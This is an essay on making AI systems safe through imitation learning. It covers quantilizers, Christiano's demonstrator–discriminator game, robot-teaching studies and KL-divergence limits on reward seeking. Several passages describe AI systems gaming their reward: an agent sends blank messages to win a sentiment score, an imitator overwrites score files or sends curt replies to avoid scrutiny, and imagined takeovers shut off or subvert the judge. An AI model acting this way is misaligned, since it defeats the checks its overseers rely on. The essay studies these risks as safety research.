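One way to imitate selectively is moment matching, which copies averages of chosen features and ignores everything else. Suppose a person answers questions with numbers. A predictor learns a bell curve that gives high probability to the person's past answers, and the imitator draws its answer from that curve. The imitator reproduces the average and spread of the person's answers, but none of the finer detail.

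Taylor also described a version that uses inverse reinforcement learning. The predictor proposes a reward function and treats the human as a noisy planner, one that usually but not always takes the more rewarding option. The predictor scores well if such a planner would probably have done what the human did. The imitator then runs the noisy planner.

This works in the block example if the only feature is whether the tower stands. Suppose the planner chooses each outcome with probability proportional to *e* raised to its reward, and a collapse has a reward of zero. A standing tower then needs a reward of ln 19, about 2.9, for the human to choose it 95% of the time. With the same rewards, a robot that must choose between stacking slowly and letting the tower collapse will stack slowly 95% of the time. It keeps the human's 5% failure rate, which an ordinary maximizer would try to reduce to zero.

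Taylor's other suggestion was to add scoring rules together. A scoring rule is proper if a predictor gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, as with the logarithmic score in retrodiction. The sum of two proper rules is also proper, so developers can combine the logarithmic score with one for matching chosen averages, and give more weight to whichever they care about more. An imitator that can match the human exactly will do so whatever the weights are, but for one that can't, the weights determine which mistakes lower its score the least.

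A heavy enough weight on success does produce the slow stacker. In the example of the robot with the lucky one-in-a-million fast stack, this means adding a penalty of *w* times the squared error in its success rate to its loss in bits. The best robot then fails 22% of the time when *w* is 1, 9% when it is 10, and 5.6% when it is 100.

Taylor conceded that nobody knew how safe this was. Where the AI does a task differently from a human, it may do it dangerously. Matching averages can itself cause dangerous behaviour. A driver who passes one metre to the left of a pothole's centre half the time, and one metre to the right the other half, has an average position at the centre and a standard deviation of one metre. An imitator that draws its position from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation will pass within half a metre of the centre 38% of the time, though the driver never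 does.

Taylor also worried about "edge instantiation", the tendency of a search for the highest score to find an extreme solution that its designers never considered. Taylor hoped that the errors in a crude model of the human, such as the noisy planner, would not lead to this, and wanted somebody to test whether they could in a realistic case. For instance, a robot that copies only how often the tower stands could sweep a cup of coffee off the table to make room for the blocks. The human never did that in any demonstration, but the cup isn't one of the features the robot copies.

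## Meeting halfway by demonstrating in ways a machine can copy

Taylor's fix changes which parts of the human's behaviour the machine copies. The year before, Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* had proposed changing the behaviour itself. If a robot can stack blocks only slowly, the human can stack them slowly too, which gives the robot a successful performance it can copy. Christiano wanted a method that finds a way to do the task within the machine's abilities and never does anything its user finds unacceptable.

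### The rules of the game

The players are again the human, the imitator and the discriminator. In each round, the human and the imitator attempt the same task, such as writing an explanation of a given quality. Nobody has to write down a definition of success as long as the discriminator can learn to recognize it.

| Player | What it has to go on | What it tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The task, and how the discriminator judges | Do the task and, subject to that, pass for the imitator |
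| Imitator | The situation, and the discriminator's verdicts | Pass for the human |
| Discriminator | Both outputs, without their authors' names | Tell which is the human's |

The human can choose how to do the task but must succeed every time, because the demonstrations are the imitator's only information about what the task is for. In ordinary adversarial training the human's examples are fixed, whereas here the human and the imitator in effect play together against the discriminator.

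Christiano assumed that play continues until one of the players is stuck, which can happen in three ways:

1. The discriminator can't tell the other two apart.
2. The human can't do the task while looking like the imitator.
3. The imitator can't look like the human.

The first outcome is the desired one. The human always succeeds and the discriminator would detect a failure, so an imitator that the discriminator can't distinguish from the human must also succeed.

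In the block-stacking example, the discriminator first learns that anyone who finishes in three seconds is human. The robot can't stack that fast, so it can pass for the human only by letting the pile collapse. The human notices that the discriminator is relying on speed and starts taking ten seconds. A ten-second stack now looks human, and the robot can produce one. If the human also discards any trial in which the pile collapses, the robot no longer gains anything by failing.

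The robot does better by stacking slowly well before the human slows down every time. Suppose its score is the chance that it does the same thing as the human, who still fails in 5% of trials. Always failing then scores 5%, so always stacking slowly scores higher once the human stacks slowly in more than 5% of trials. The robot can't become fully indistinguishable from the human until the human stops stacking in three seconds, because any stack that fast identifies the human.

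Cohen's stronger objection to the block-stacking example was that a robot needs some standard of "better" to prefer a slow stack. In this game the human supplies the standard by deciding that a slow stack is worth demonstrating, and the robot only has to copy the demonstration.

### What human and machine can both do

Christiano called the range of tasks that the game can teach the "intersection" of the human and the imitator. Let X be the task. The discriminator's rule divides all the ways of achieving X into a set H, which it attributes to the human, and a set A, which it attributes to the imitator. The intersection can achieve X if the discriminator cannot learn any division for which both of these are true:

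- The human cannot learn to achieve X by a means in A.
- The imitator cannot learn to achieve X by a means in H.

Suppose the human and the imitator can both learn the same way of doing the task. If the discriminator puts it in A, the human can use it to pass for the imitator. If the discriminator puts it in H, the imitator can use it to pass for the human. Either way, one of the two conditions fails. If they have no way in common, the discriminator can put all of the human's ways in H and everything else in A, and neither player can pass for the other. So if the discriminator can learn any division, the game teaches exactly those tasks that the human and the imitator can do in at least one identical way.

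Real discriminators can learn to make only some distinctions, so Christiano defined the intersection relative to a particular discriminator. Two ways of doing a task can differ slightly and still count as shared if that discriminator can't learn to tell them apart. A weaker discriminator therefore makes more tasks teachable, but the machine's copy is less exact.

The intersection can be much weaker than either player. Christiano's example is a human who can only walk and a machine that can only crawl. Both can cross a room, but their intersection can't move at all. A real person could get down and crawl, and the machine could then learn to cross the room from that demonstration.

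A teacher and its student can also differ in what they see. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained one program to teach another to cross a grid with a maze in the middle. A safe path runs through the maze between cells of lava. The teacher can tell the path from the lava, but to the student both look occupied. Only the teacher can find its way through the maze, but either of them can go around it.

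A teacher trained only for its own score went through the maze, partly because each new path cell earned it points. Students trained to copy it failed. The researchers then penalized the teacher for visiting places where the student could not predict its actions. The teacher learned to go around the maze, and the student reached the goal in every test run.

### The player who stops collecting stars

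In the video-game example, the learner wastes its time chasing stars that it can't learn to collect, because the discriminator treats them as a sign of a human player. To remedy this, Christiano proposes in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that the human find out what the discriminator has learned. If its rule is a weighted sum of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, the human may be able to see from the weights that stars count heavily. Otherwise the human can play a few games and watch what makes the discriminator classify the player as human.

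The human then stops collecting stars, but otherwise plays for the highest possible score. After retraining on the new games, the discriminator can't use stars any more, because neither player collects them. It might use the score instead, since the learner is still playing badly. That rule is much better for the learner, which can now look more human by winning more points. If the human used to average 1,000 points, 40 of them from stars, the learner can now work its way up to 960.

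The discriminator may then find another giveaway, and the human has to adjust again. Some giveaways are hard to remove because a person and a program may, for instance, take differently shaped routes through a level, and the person may be unable to imitate the program's. Christiano suggested letting the human direct an AI-controlled character with instructions like "move to point X", so that the program makes the small movements. Another suggestion was to start from the human's route and use gradient descent, a long series of small automatic adjustments, to find a nearby route that fools the discriminator. This is riskier, because the search might exploit a flaw in the discriminator and produce a route that is no easier for the learner to follow.

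Christiano noted that in a contest between two sides with opposite interests, either side can move first without changing the game's essential character. If the discriminator commits to a rule first, the human has an advantage, because they can study that one rule instead of thinking about every rule the discriminator might learn. But the discriminator then has to be good enough to predict how the human will approach the task.

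### Checking only a few decisions

Playing the full game for every decision would take far too much human time. Christiano therefore combined it with counterfactual oversight, in which a human checks a small sample of decisions and the system always acts as if the current one might be checked. Each decision goes like this:

1. The imitator receives enough data to understand the situation, including what its users want, and outputs an action *x*.
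2. Most of the time, the system carries out *x* and moves on to the next decision.
3. Occasionally, the system pauses before carrying out *x* and contacts the human. It does so at random, or when a separate adversarial system suspects a mistake.
4. The human studies the situation without seeing *x*. The discriminator also receives data on the situation without *x*, and the human can interact with it to learn how it will judge.
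5. The human, perhaps with help from other AI systems, produces an action *x*′. It has to be what the human wants done and should also be likely to pass for the imitator's.
6. The discriminator sees both actions and guesses which is which. A right guess earns it 1 and costs the imitator 1, and a wrong guess does the reverse.

The imitator chooses *x* to maximize its expected score, assuming this decision will be checked. Suppose it answers 10,000 emails a day for a manager, and the system pauses on one in a thousand so that the manager can write the reply. The manager writes ten replies, and the other 9,990 are sent unseen and unscored. The imitator can't predict which emails will be checked, so its best policy is to write every reply as the manager would during a check.

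Random checks do little to prevent rare disasters. If the imitator makes a disastrous mistake once in a million decisions, and one decision in a thousand is checked, a check will fall on such a mistake about once in a billion decisions. By then the system will have carried out about a thousand other such mistakes. Protection depends mostly on the adversarial system, which has to recognize a suspicious action before it does any harm.

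### What the scheme requires

In this scheme, the human as well as the program has to learn from the discriminator's judgments, because the human can't avoid giveaways without understanding what they are. Christiano suggested three solutions: giving feedback detailed enough for the human to learn by trial and error, using a discriminator whose workings people can inspect, or training the discriminator to explain its judgments. In an Arbital post on extending apprenticeship learning, Christiano called this a novel kind of transparency and thought its difficulty would be hard to judge without trying it.

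The discriminator and the imitator also need to be roughly equal in ability, as experience with GANs had shown. Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, trained one language model to write reasoning in a particular style and another to tell its output from genuine examples. The discriminator was initially smaller than the imitator, and within a few hundred steps it was relying on shortcuts. It still did well on new pairs of examples, but the imitator could learn nothing from its judgments. Wang then made the discriminator at least as large as the imitator.

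A shortcut would also waste the human's effort. If the discriminator recognizes the imitator by its double spaces after full stops, the human can learn to type double spaces, but this doesn't make the task easier to copy. A discriminator that is far too strong detects differences that no demonstration can remove. The intersection, as Christiano defines it, then shrinks, perhaps to nothing.

Christiano expected that the human would often need AI assistants, both to understand the discriminator and to work out a suitable way of doing the task. Researchers already do part of this, since they tend to choose tasks that existing systems can manage and demonstrate them in ways those systems can copy. Christiano wanted to make this explicit so that people could ask how it would scale as machines improve and human time becomes relatively more expensive. Repeated rounds of adjustment might then be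 less of a burden, since only learners too weak to anticipate how the game will develop need them.

### Safety, and what it costs

Christiano thought the scheme was safe mainly because no part of it optimizes for consequences in the outside world. The imitator and the discriminator are trained only to do well in a guessing game, and the human decides how to achieve the task. Christiano concluded that a "carefully engineered catastrophe" was much less likely than with a maximizer. The discriminator adds some protection, since a catastrophic output would let it identify the imitator. Cohen questioned whether the imitator's incentives were harmless, because it might do better in the game by interfering with the discriminator.

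The scheme also pushes the human to work in unnatural ways, which could undermine the good judgment that the safety argument relies on. Suppose a pharmacist phones the doctor whenever a dose looks wrong, but the imitator can't make phone calls, so the calls reveal which of the two is human. A pharmacist who stops calling is easier to copy, but both the pharmacist and the copy then dispense doses that a call would have corrected. Under Christiano's rules, the pharmacist should refuse to stop, because doing the task properly comes first, and the game should stall. This works only if the pharmacist regards the calls as part of the task rather than as a habit to drop.

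Cohen suspected in 2019 that meeting halfway combined the worst of approval-direction and imitation, or at least did no better than imitation. Meeting halfway does no better when the machine can already copy the human's normal behaviour, because there is nothing to adjust. But the block-stacking robot is a counterexample to the general claim, since it fails every time with plain imitation and succeeds with meeting halfway.

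Christiano's scheme compares less favourably with approval-direction. An approval-directed robot would also stack the blocks slowly, but nobody would have to demonstrate how, and it could even use a method that no human can perform. In Christiano's scheme, however, the machine never looks for actions that will impress a rater, so it has less reason to manipulate one. Cohen's complaint about performance is therefore fair, but it leaves out this reason for accepting worse performance.

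Limiting demonstrations to methods a machine can copy could make the results much worse. Suppose the task is to explain a new medical treatment. A science writer would phone six specialists, while the machine would read 10,000 papers. Neither can use the other's method, but both can read twenty papers, so the writer demonstrates the task that way. The explanation may be worse than one produced by either original method. If twenty papers aren't enough, the machine can't learn the task this way at all. Christiano acknowledged that in many cases a machine can do a task only by using techniques that a human cannot imitate.

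Christiano's answer was bootstrapping, which means giving AI assistants to the human and training the next system to copy the assisted human. With an assistant that can search and summarize 10,000 papers, the science writer can demonstrate something much closer to the machine's method. Christiano considered the problem structurally the same as getting superhuman performance out of imitation, and was less sure how often bootstrapping would work here than with approval-directed agents. Bootstrapping also needs a first set of assistants, which have to come from what an unaided human and the machine can both do, or from some other method that needs its own safety argument.

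### People who learn a robot's limits

Robotics researchers have since tested the idea that demonstrators should adapt to what the learner can reproduce, because people often move in ways that robot arms can't. Their work resembles Christiano's proposal but grew out of earlier robotics research instead.

In *ARMADA* (Nechyporenko, Hoque and colleagues, 2024), 15 people wearing headsets used their bare hands to demonstrate three tasks, including pulling a tissue out of a box. In one condition, the headset showed them a virtual robot following their movements. The researchers then replayed the recorded movements on real robot arms. The replays succeeded 71.1% of the time when people had seen the virtual robot, compared with 1.3% when they had not.

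The researchers then hid the virtual robot and asked people to imagine how it would respond. On average, 33% of those replays succeeded, so people had learned something about the robot's limits that they could use without the display. This is encouraging for Christiano's hope that a human could learn by trial and error what a discriminator will accept. However, everyone went through the conditions in the same order, so practice probably explains part of the improvement. The software can also display "Slow Down" when someone moves too fast for the robot. Christiano's block-stacker needs the same advice, but the study did not test that warning.

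Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, had robots learn from demonstrations rather than just replay them. Participants held a copy of the robot's gripper. One model estimated which command would make the robot follow each movement, and another predicted where that command would take the robot. The larger the gap between the prediction and the person's movement, the less feasible the movement was.

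All 15 participants first gave demonstrations without feedback. Five of them then saw a colour-coded picture of each movement after making it, five felt the handle vibrate when they moved in a way the robot couldn't follow, and five had both. The robots had to carry a peg around an obstacle and insert it, or trace a circle five times. They succeeded this often:

| Feedback to the demonstrator | Inserting the peg | Tracing the circle |
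|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.7% |
| Picture only | 78% | 60% |
| Vibration only | 66% | 80% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

With feedback, people kept the peg within the robot's reach and slowed down enough for the robot to trace the circle. On the peg task, vibration alone led to the most feasible demonstrations, but people's movements also varied more, which probably made them harder to learn from.

For the robots in the last three rows, training also left out the least feasible parts of the demonstrations. When Takahashi and colleagues removed that step from the version with both kinds of feedback, the robot still succeeded 88% of the time on each task, so almost all of the improvement came from the demonstrations themselves, although practice may again have contributed. The step mattered much more with only the first half of the demonstrations, when people were still adjusting. There it raised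 success on the peg task from 32% to 76%.

Newer systems make this kind of feedback easier to use. *FeasibleCap* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) attaches an iPhone to a handheld gripper. The phone checks 60 times a second whether the robot could reach the same position, move its joints fast enough and avoid hitting itself. It also displays a virtual arm that turns yellow and then red as the person approaches the robot's limits. The improvement was greatest when people tossed objects, because small differences in speed determine whether a robot can follow. *RUMI* (2026) shows the robot's pose in a headset while the person works.

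Without feedback about the robot, people who are trying to teach may adapt their demonstrations in ways that don't make them easier for it to copy. *Showing versus Doing* (2026), first presented at a conference in 2016, models a good teacher as someone who chooses the demonstration that best reveals the goal to an observer, and reports that people's behaviour matched the model's qualitative predictions. A person teaching a robot to stack blocks might line them up with exaggerated care but still move too quickly for the robot to copy.

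All these systems calculate feasibility from a model of the robot's body. Christiano's discriminator would have to learn the machine's limits from its behaviour, which is harder. For a task like writing, this may be the only option, because a language model's limits aren't known in advance the way a robot's joint limits are.

### When the teacher is another program

Messikommer and colleagues tested their teacher on two harder tasks than the maze. The teacher received the ordinary task reward minus a penalty based on the KL divergence of the student's actions from the teacher's. In one task, a robot had to open a drawer, and the student saw the scene through a camera that the robot's arm could block. The penalized teacher learned to keep the handle in view, and the student's success rate rose from 61% to 88%. In the other task, a simulated drone had to avoid pillars. The teacher learned to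 point the camera in the direction of flight, which raised the student's success rate from 38% to 46%, though the rate varied by a similar amount between training runs.

The teachers succeeded almost every time, with or without the penalty, so a teacher's success rate is a poor predictor of how well a student can learn from it. These teachers are also maximizers, so Christiano's safety argument, which depends on a human choosing how to do the task, does not apply to a student that copies one.

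*Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines what makes a teacher possible to copy. The teacher must act the same way in any two situations the student can't tell apart, and its method must still work when the student makes small errors.

The student had to insert letter-shaped pegs into slots with about 4 millimetres of clearance. The teacher was a scripted program that had access to the exact position of everything, while the student had only images from a camera on its hand and the positions of its joints. After training on plain demonstrations, the student solved 13 of 80 test episodes.

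One cause was that the teacher paused to let things settle, sometimes for longer than the student planned ahead. The student had no memory, so when it saw a scene in which the teacher had been waiting, it waited, saw the same scene and waited again. One version failed all 240 attempts, typically because it held the peg in its slot until time ran out. Another cause was that the teacher always gripped the peg exactly where it intended to, so the demonstrations never showed how to recover from a poor grip.

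Zhang and colleagues shortened the pauses, made the teacher grip off-centre and correct deliberate misalignments, and let the teacher take over when the student got into trouble. One revised version solved 61 episodes, up from its predecessor's 34, despite training on 6% fewer demonstrations. The official competition score for the task rose from 0.44 to 0.82 with the same student network, and eventually to 0.88.

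Developers of language models have also begun to adapt demonstrations to the learner. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) observes that a large model's reasoning can be correct but hard for a small model to learn from, and proposes reformatting it for the small model. Wang kept the answers that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had given to 5,000 prompts, replaced its reasoning with new reasoning in the style of Alibaba's Qwen models, and trained a small Qwen model on the result. In this experiment, a judging model checked whether a demonstration looked like the learner's own work, much as Christiano's discriminator does when it guides the human.

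The small model trained on the rewritten reasoning scored 68.3% on one coding test and 59.5% on another. A model trained on Fable 5's original reasoning scored 64.6% and 52.4%. Wang trained each model only once, and the comparison model's score on the first test fell to 33.5% partway through training before recovering, so the 3.7-point lead there is weak evidence. The second result is more convincing because the model trained on the rewritten reasoning was ahead at all five checkpoints.

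## The optimization that remains in the imitation objective

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano bases his safety case for meeting halfway on the claim that no process in the scheme is "explicitly or implicitly optimizing for any external consequence". But training optimizes the imitator and the discriminator for their scores in the guessing game, and those scores come from a computer that is part of the world. Whether the claim holds depends on what the score rewards, how much of the future it covers, and whether a system can change its score by acting on the world.

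### One round or many

In the Parkinson's example, the score is the probability of a cure, so robotic laboratories raise it. In the guessing game, the score depends on whether the discriminator mistakes the imitator's output for the human's, so a cure wouldn't raise it.

Events in the world can still matter if they affect later scores. Christiano ruled this out by having the imitator maximize only its expected score in the current round. Suppose instead that an imitator answers a manager's email and is scored over two rounds. On easy questions it passes for the manager and averages 0. On hard ones the discriminator is right 90% of the time, so the imitator averages −0.8. The manager's usual friendly reply leads to a hard follow-up question half the time and an easy one otherwise. A curt reply leads to a hard follow-up only 10% of the time, but it looks slightly unlike the manager and lowers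 the current score by 0.1. Because the curt reply raises the expected score in the second round by 0.32, an imitator maximizing its total score would send it.

| Reply | This round | Next round, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Curt | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.18 |

The friendly reply scores best if only the current round counts, but the curt reply scores best if both rounds count. In that second case, the imitator learns to steer customers away from questions it can't answer convincingly.

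Some imitation methods need to optimize over more than one round. Ho and Ermon's GAIL adds up the discriminator's scores over a whole run, so a method of this kind can teach a car to correct its steering before it drifts somewhere the expert never went. This optimizes future states of the world, although it favours states the expert visited. Christiano's claim therefore holds for a one-round score, but not for some of the most successful imitation learning.

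### Tampering with the discriminator

Cohen objected in 2019 that the imitator has an incentive to take over the world so that it can shut off the discriminator. Cohen later partly retracted this objection because it had treated the imitator as too much of an agent. In existing GANs, the discriminator affects the imitator only through adjustments during training, and the imitator has no beliefs about how events in the world might affect the discriminator's output. Cohen thought the incentive might reappear with some kinds of discriminator, but wasn't sure.

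The retraction fits image generators well. Their training program calculates how changing each pixel would change the discriminator's estimate while holding the discriminator fixed, so it would not reward a picture for crashing the discriminator. Reinforcement learning, which researchers have used for text, offers less protection because it reinforces any output followed by a high reward, whatever made the reward high. If the imitator writes a program that overwrites the score file with better scores when run, training will make such programs more common.

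An imitator could raise its score by writing a program that overwrites the scores. Christiano's scheme guards against this by having the discriminator compare each output with the human's before anyone acts on it. The scheme must also give the imitator no credit for helping itself in later rounds, because an earlier, unchecked program might already have run. The imitator can still raise its score with an output that exploits a flaw in how the discriminator processes text.

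A commenter on *The AI That Pretends To Be Human* suggested making the discriminator an algorithm that the imitator runs to evaluate its possible actions, calling this "a logical rather than physical connection". A system that learns to maximize a signal arriving through a wire can succeed by taking over the wire. If it instead chooses the output *x* with the highest value of a fixed formula D(*x*), tampering with the computer doesn't help, because that doesn't change the formula's value for any output.

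The post itself pointed out that the test never has to take place, as long as the AI acts as if it would. For an AI controlling a robot, it proposed that the AI choose each movement as if its outputs went to the discriminator instead of the robot, so the AI would gain nothing by using the robot to alter its own hardware. These designs stop a system from interfering with the judge, but they don't make the judge accurate. The commenter who proposed the logical connection also warned that the images GANs score highest don't look very natural.

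The discriminator also maximizes a score. Another commenter imagined it destroying all humans so that it could correctly label every answer as an AI's. That would fail in Christiano's game because each checked round needs an answer from a human. A milder problem remains because the human questions the discriminator before acting, and the discriminator scores better if its replies lead the human to do something easy to recognize. Operators could avoid this by training it only on its guesses about finished pairs of answers, and letting the human consult those guesses but not converse with it.

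### Operating on the person

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a system told to do what a trusted human would have done might perform brain surgery on that human to find out what that is. This danger doesn't involve the judge.

Surgery on the scientist would give the system information about the scientist's answer. Suppose the system gives the actual answer a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 3 bits under retrodiction. If surgery would let it raise that probability to 1/2, its loss would fall to 1 bit. The score has no term for the scientist's health, so a system that plans for the best score and can order the surgery before answering will do so.

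A one-round score doesn't help when the AI investigates and answers in the same round, as it does if it can search the web and send messages before it replies. Turning the discriminator into a formula doesn't help either, because the surgery genuinely improves the answer. Defining the target as what the human would have done without interference rules out surgery that changes the human's answer, but not surgery that only reveals it.

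Two designs do work. The first separates prediction from data collection. The imitator receives a question and whatever data its operators have gathered, and it can only answer. In training, it is scored against answers the human has already written, which it cannot alter. The second design applies the imitation test to every step of the investigation. A request for surgery is then an output like any other, and if the human scientist would never send it, it is a very bad imitation. The drawback of this design is that the system can investigate only in ways the human would.

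### Quantilizers

A pure imitator has no goal in the world and no way to do better than the person it imitates. Taylor's quantilizer, described in 2015, adds a goal but limits how far it can move the system away from human behaviour. As MIRI's *New paper* explains, a quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. It is an ordinary imitator when *q* is 1 and becomes a maximizer as *q* shrinks towards 0.

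Let P(a) be the person's probability of taking action *a*, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Discarding everything outside the top fraction *q* makes each remaining action 1/*q* times as likely, so

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action.

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does that the goal leaves out. It can be anything, provided it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(a)·c(a).

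The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what the person would cause. Nobody needs to know what the harm is.

With *q* = 0.01, the limit is 100 times the person's expected harm. Suppose the lead scientist in the Parkinson's example might write any of 1,000 equally likely plans, and the plan for robotic laboratories ranks first. The scientist proposes that plan 0.1% of the time. The quantilizer picks from the top ten plans, so it proposes that plan 10% of the time, which is exactly the limit. A maximizer always proposes it. If the scientist would propose it only once in a million times, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000.

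Taylor also proved that no strategy can serve the goal better than a quantilizer while keeping to the same limit on harm. The limit has to hold for every possible kind of harm, including one that only a single action causes, so no action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely. A quantilizer makes the best actions 1/*q* times as likely, which is the most the limit allows.

An older suggestion was to build a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% confidence might first find a plan to make as many as physically possible, and accept it. A satisficer could also build a maximizer to carry out the task. A quantilizer is unlikely to do either if its base distribution gives such plans very low probability.

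The same arithmetic applies to Armstrong's plan to select a person's rare successes. Christiano said that requiring an output both to solve the task and to seem human is equivalent to quantilization.

How much protection the bound gives depends on the base distribution. Ryan Carey argued in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that people may forget some failures when they specify a goal, but should not leave out mistakes they often make. Taylor and colleagues thought the main problem was finding a distribution from which a random action is safe and a random action in the top 1% probably solves the task. If a scientist has one chance in a million of writing a plan that works, *q* has to be about one in a million, and the bound then allows a million times the scientist's expected harm.

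Repeated decisions also weaken a quantilizer's safety guarantee. Suppose a disaster requires a particular choice in each of three decisions, and the person makes each of those choices 1% of the time, so the person causes the disaster once in a million runs. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that handles each decision separately can make all three choices every time. Quantilizing whole plans for the three decisions keeps the risk to at most one in 10,000, but it allows less improvement in each decision.

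Taylor gave a more extreme example, in which an AI buys or sells a share every minute while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and eventually runs them as a program. Each trade alone is ordinary, but the right sequence would encode a dangerous AI. The example showed that limiting each decision separately doesn't limit their combined effect, though Taylor didn't expect separate quantilizers to write such a program.

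### Seeking reward while staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models combine imitation and reward through the KL penalty instead. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, notes that best practices differ between learning from human feedback and learning from answers that a program can verify. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence, in natural logarithms, the best policy is

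π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where π₀ is the reference model and R the reward, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives.

The exponential makes this policy very sensitive to β. Suppose the reference model chooses an action once in a million times, and that action has a reward of 1 while everything else has a reward of 0. The best policy takes that action 2.2% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.05.

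A fixed limit on the divergence is steadier but still looser than a quantilizer's. A quantilizer's divergence from its base distribution is log₂(1/*q*), or 6.6 bits when *q* is 0.01. Because KL divergence is an average, a system with the same allowance can spend it all on one rare action. For an action with a base probability of one in a million, the highest probabilities allowed are:

| Divergence from the base | Quantilizer | KL limit alone |
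|---|---|---|
| 1 bit (*q* = 0.5) | 0.0002% | 7% |
| 6.6 bits (*q* = 0.01) | 0.01% | 38% |

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a penalty on divergence from a reference model limits how much a policy changes, but not in which direction. The penalty keeps cheating rare only if the reference model rarely cheats and the allowed divergence is small.

### When the reference is only a model of the person

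These figures take the base probabilities as given. In practice, those probabilities come from a trained imitator, which may assign some probability to things the person would never do. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues proved how much an agent could exploit that difference. They considered an ideal predictor that weighs every computable model of the person and halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program.

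Suppose an event E happens for the first time. For any total reward *v* below the maximum achievable, there is a policy that earns more than *v* and whose divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, is at most about

K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits.

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the function that adds up the rewards, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and *d* is a small constant.

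In the proof, every model of the person has a modified copy that behaves the same until E, then searches for a policy that earns more than *v* and follows it. If the copy's extra code takes 300 bits, the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy at least about 2⁻³⁰⁰ of its total probability, so the penalty for following that policy is at most about 300 bits. This bound doesn't depend on how many actions the agent takes, so over a million actions the penalty averages at most about 0.0003 bits per action.

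The bound doesn't depend explicitly on the amount of training data. More data helps only because simple events stop being new once they appear in it, so the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that this description length grows extremely slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

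The theorem shows that a high-reward policy is within reach, but does not establish whether that policy is harmful. The argument that it is harmful also requires assuming that an agent can get close to the maximum reward only by something like seizing control of how it is rewarded, and that the agent is clever enough to see this. Because nobody can build the ideal predictor, the paper also includes an experiment.

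An agent trained by reinforcement learning played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was a program's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's policy could diverge from Mixtral's behaviour by a fixed total of 14 or 29 bits per conversation. The researchers chose a fixed total because they couldn't tune the usual penalty for diverging at each token (a word or piece of a word). Once the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that stopped the agent from learning at all.

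With the larger allowance, the agent learned to send blank messages. The student answered with blanks, which the sentiment program rated as neutral, worth 0.5 each. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of these exchanges. It used most of its allowance at the start, because once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 14 bits, the agent managed this only some of the time.

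An allowance of 14 bits corresponds to about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would stay silent when a student wrote "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent's behavior differed more from people's than from that of the model of people. GPT-3.5, another language model, rated the untrained Mixtral teacher above the agent in 89% of comparisons at the larger allowance and 85% at the smaller.

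Blank replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total divergence allowance, although the average divergence per token was lower. Developers who look only at that average could miss such a change. The experiment leaves one step of the theory untested, because blank replies were simple for reasons unrelated to their reward.

When a system combines imitation with reward, the limit on divergence therefore protects people only to the extent that the imitator rules out what the person would never do. Cohen and Hutter's 2025 defence is compatible with this because it concerns systems that learn only to imitate.

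### Making the limit stricter

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring divergence from the cautious imitator of 2021, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its remaining models gives it. If one of those models gives an action a probability of 0, any finite limit on divergence rules out that action. As long as the correct model of the person is among those remaining, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so any policy within a certain divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the person.

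Like that imitator, the agent must sometimes stop and ask for help. Nobody has a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far the agent can surpass people, though they expect it could still be "decently" superhuman.

That last concession drew the main objection in a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues. One commenter wrote that the plan works until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that if past rewards are a good guide to future ones, past behaviour should also be a good guide to what is normal in a new situation. The response was that rewards extend further, since a person can sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria even if no person would take some of the steps. The objection is right about usefulness, but it leaves open how to tell a strange step that helps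 from one that exploits the reward, which is the problem the limit was meant to solve.

Another reader suggested penalizing unusual behaviour at several scales, so that each token and a summary of the whole conversation would both have to look normal. That might catch the silent teacher. A reply to *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* gives a reason to try this. Its writer thinks the ordinary penalty works mostly sentence by sentence, and that a model can still write long, natural paragraphs that lead up to blatant cheating.

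*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds the caution into the reward model instead. Policies did much better with a KL penalty than without one when the reward model was ordinary, but they did better without the penalty when the reward model had been trained to be pessimistic. If that holds for more capable systems, developers could drop the imitator as a safeguard, but they would depend entirely on the reward model to detect harmful behaviour that no person had shown it.

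## Whether a good predictor of humans contains an optimizer of its own

Cohen and Hutter defend only systems that learn to imitate and never learn to seek reward. Even these might not be safe, because training rewards accurate predictions of people regardless of how the system produces them. A network could produce them using an inner optimizer, a part that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. If that goal were something other than accurate prediction, the system might imitate its user faithfully for years and then stop.

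### When planning inside a predictor is harmless

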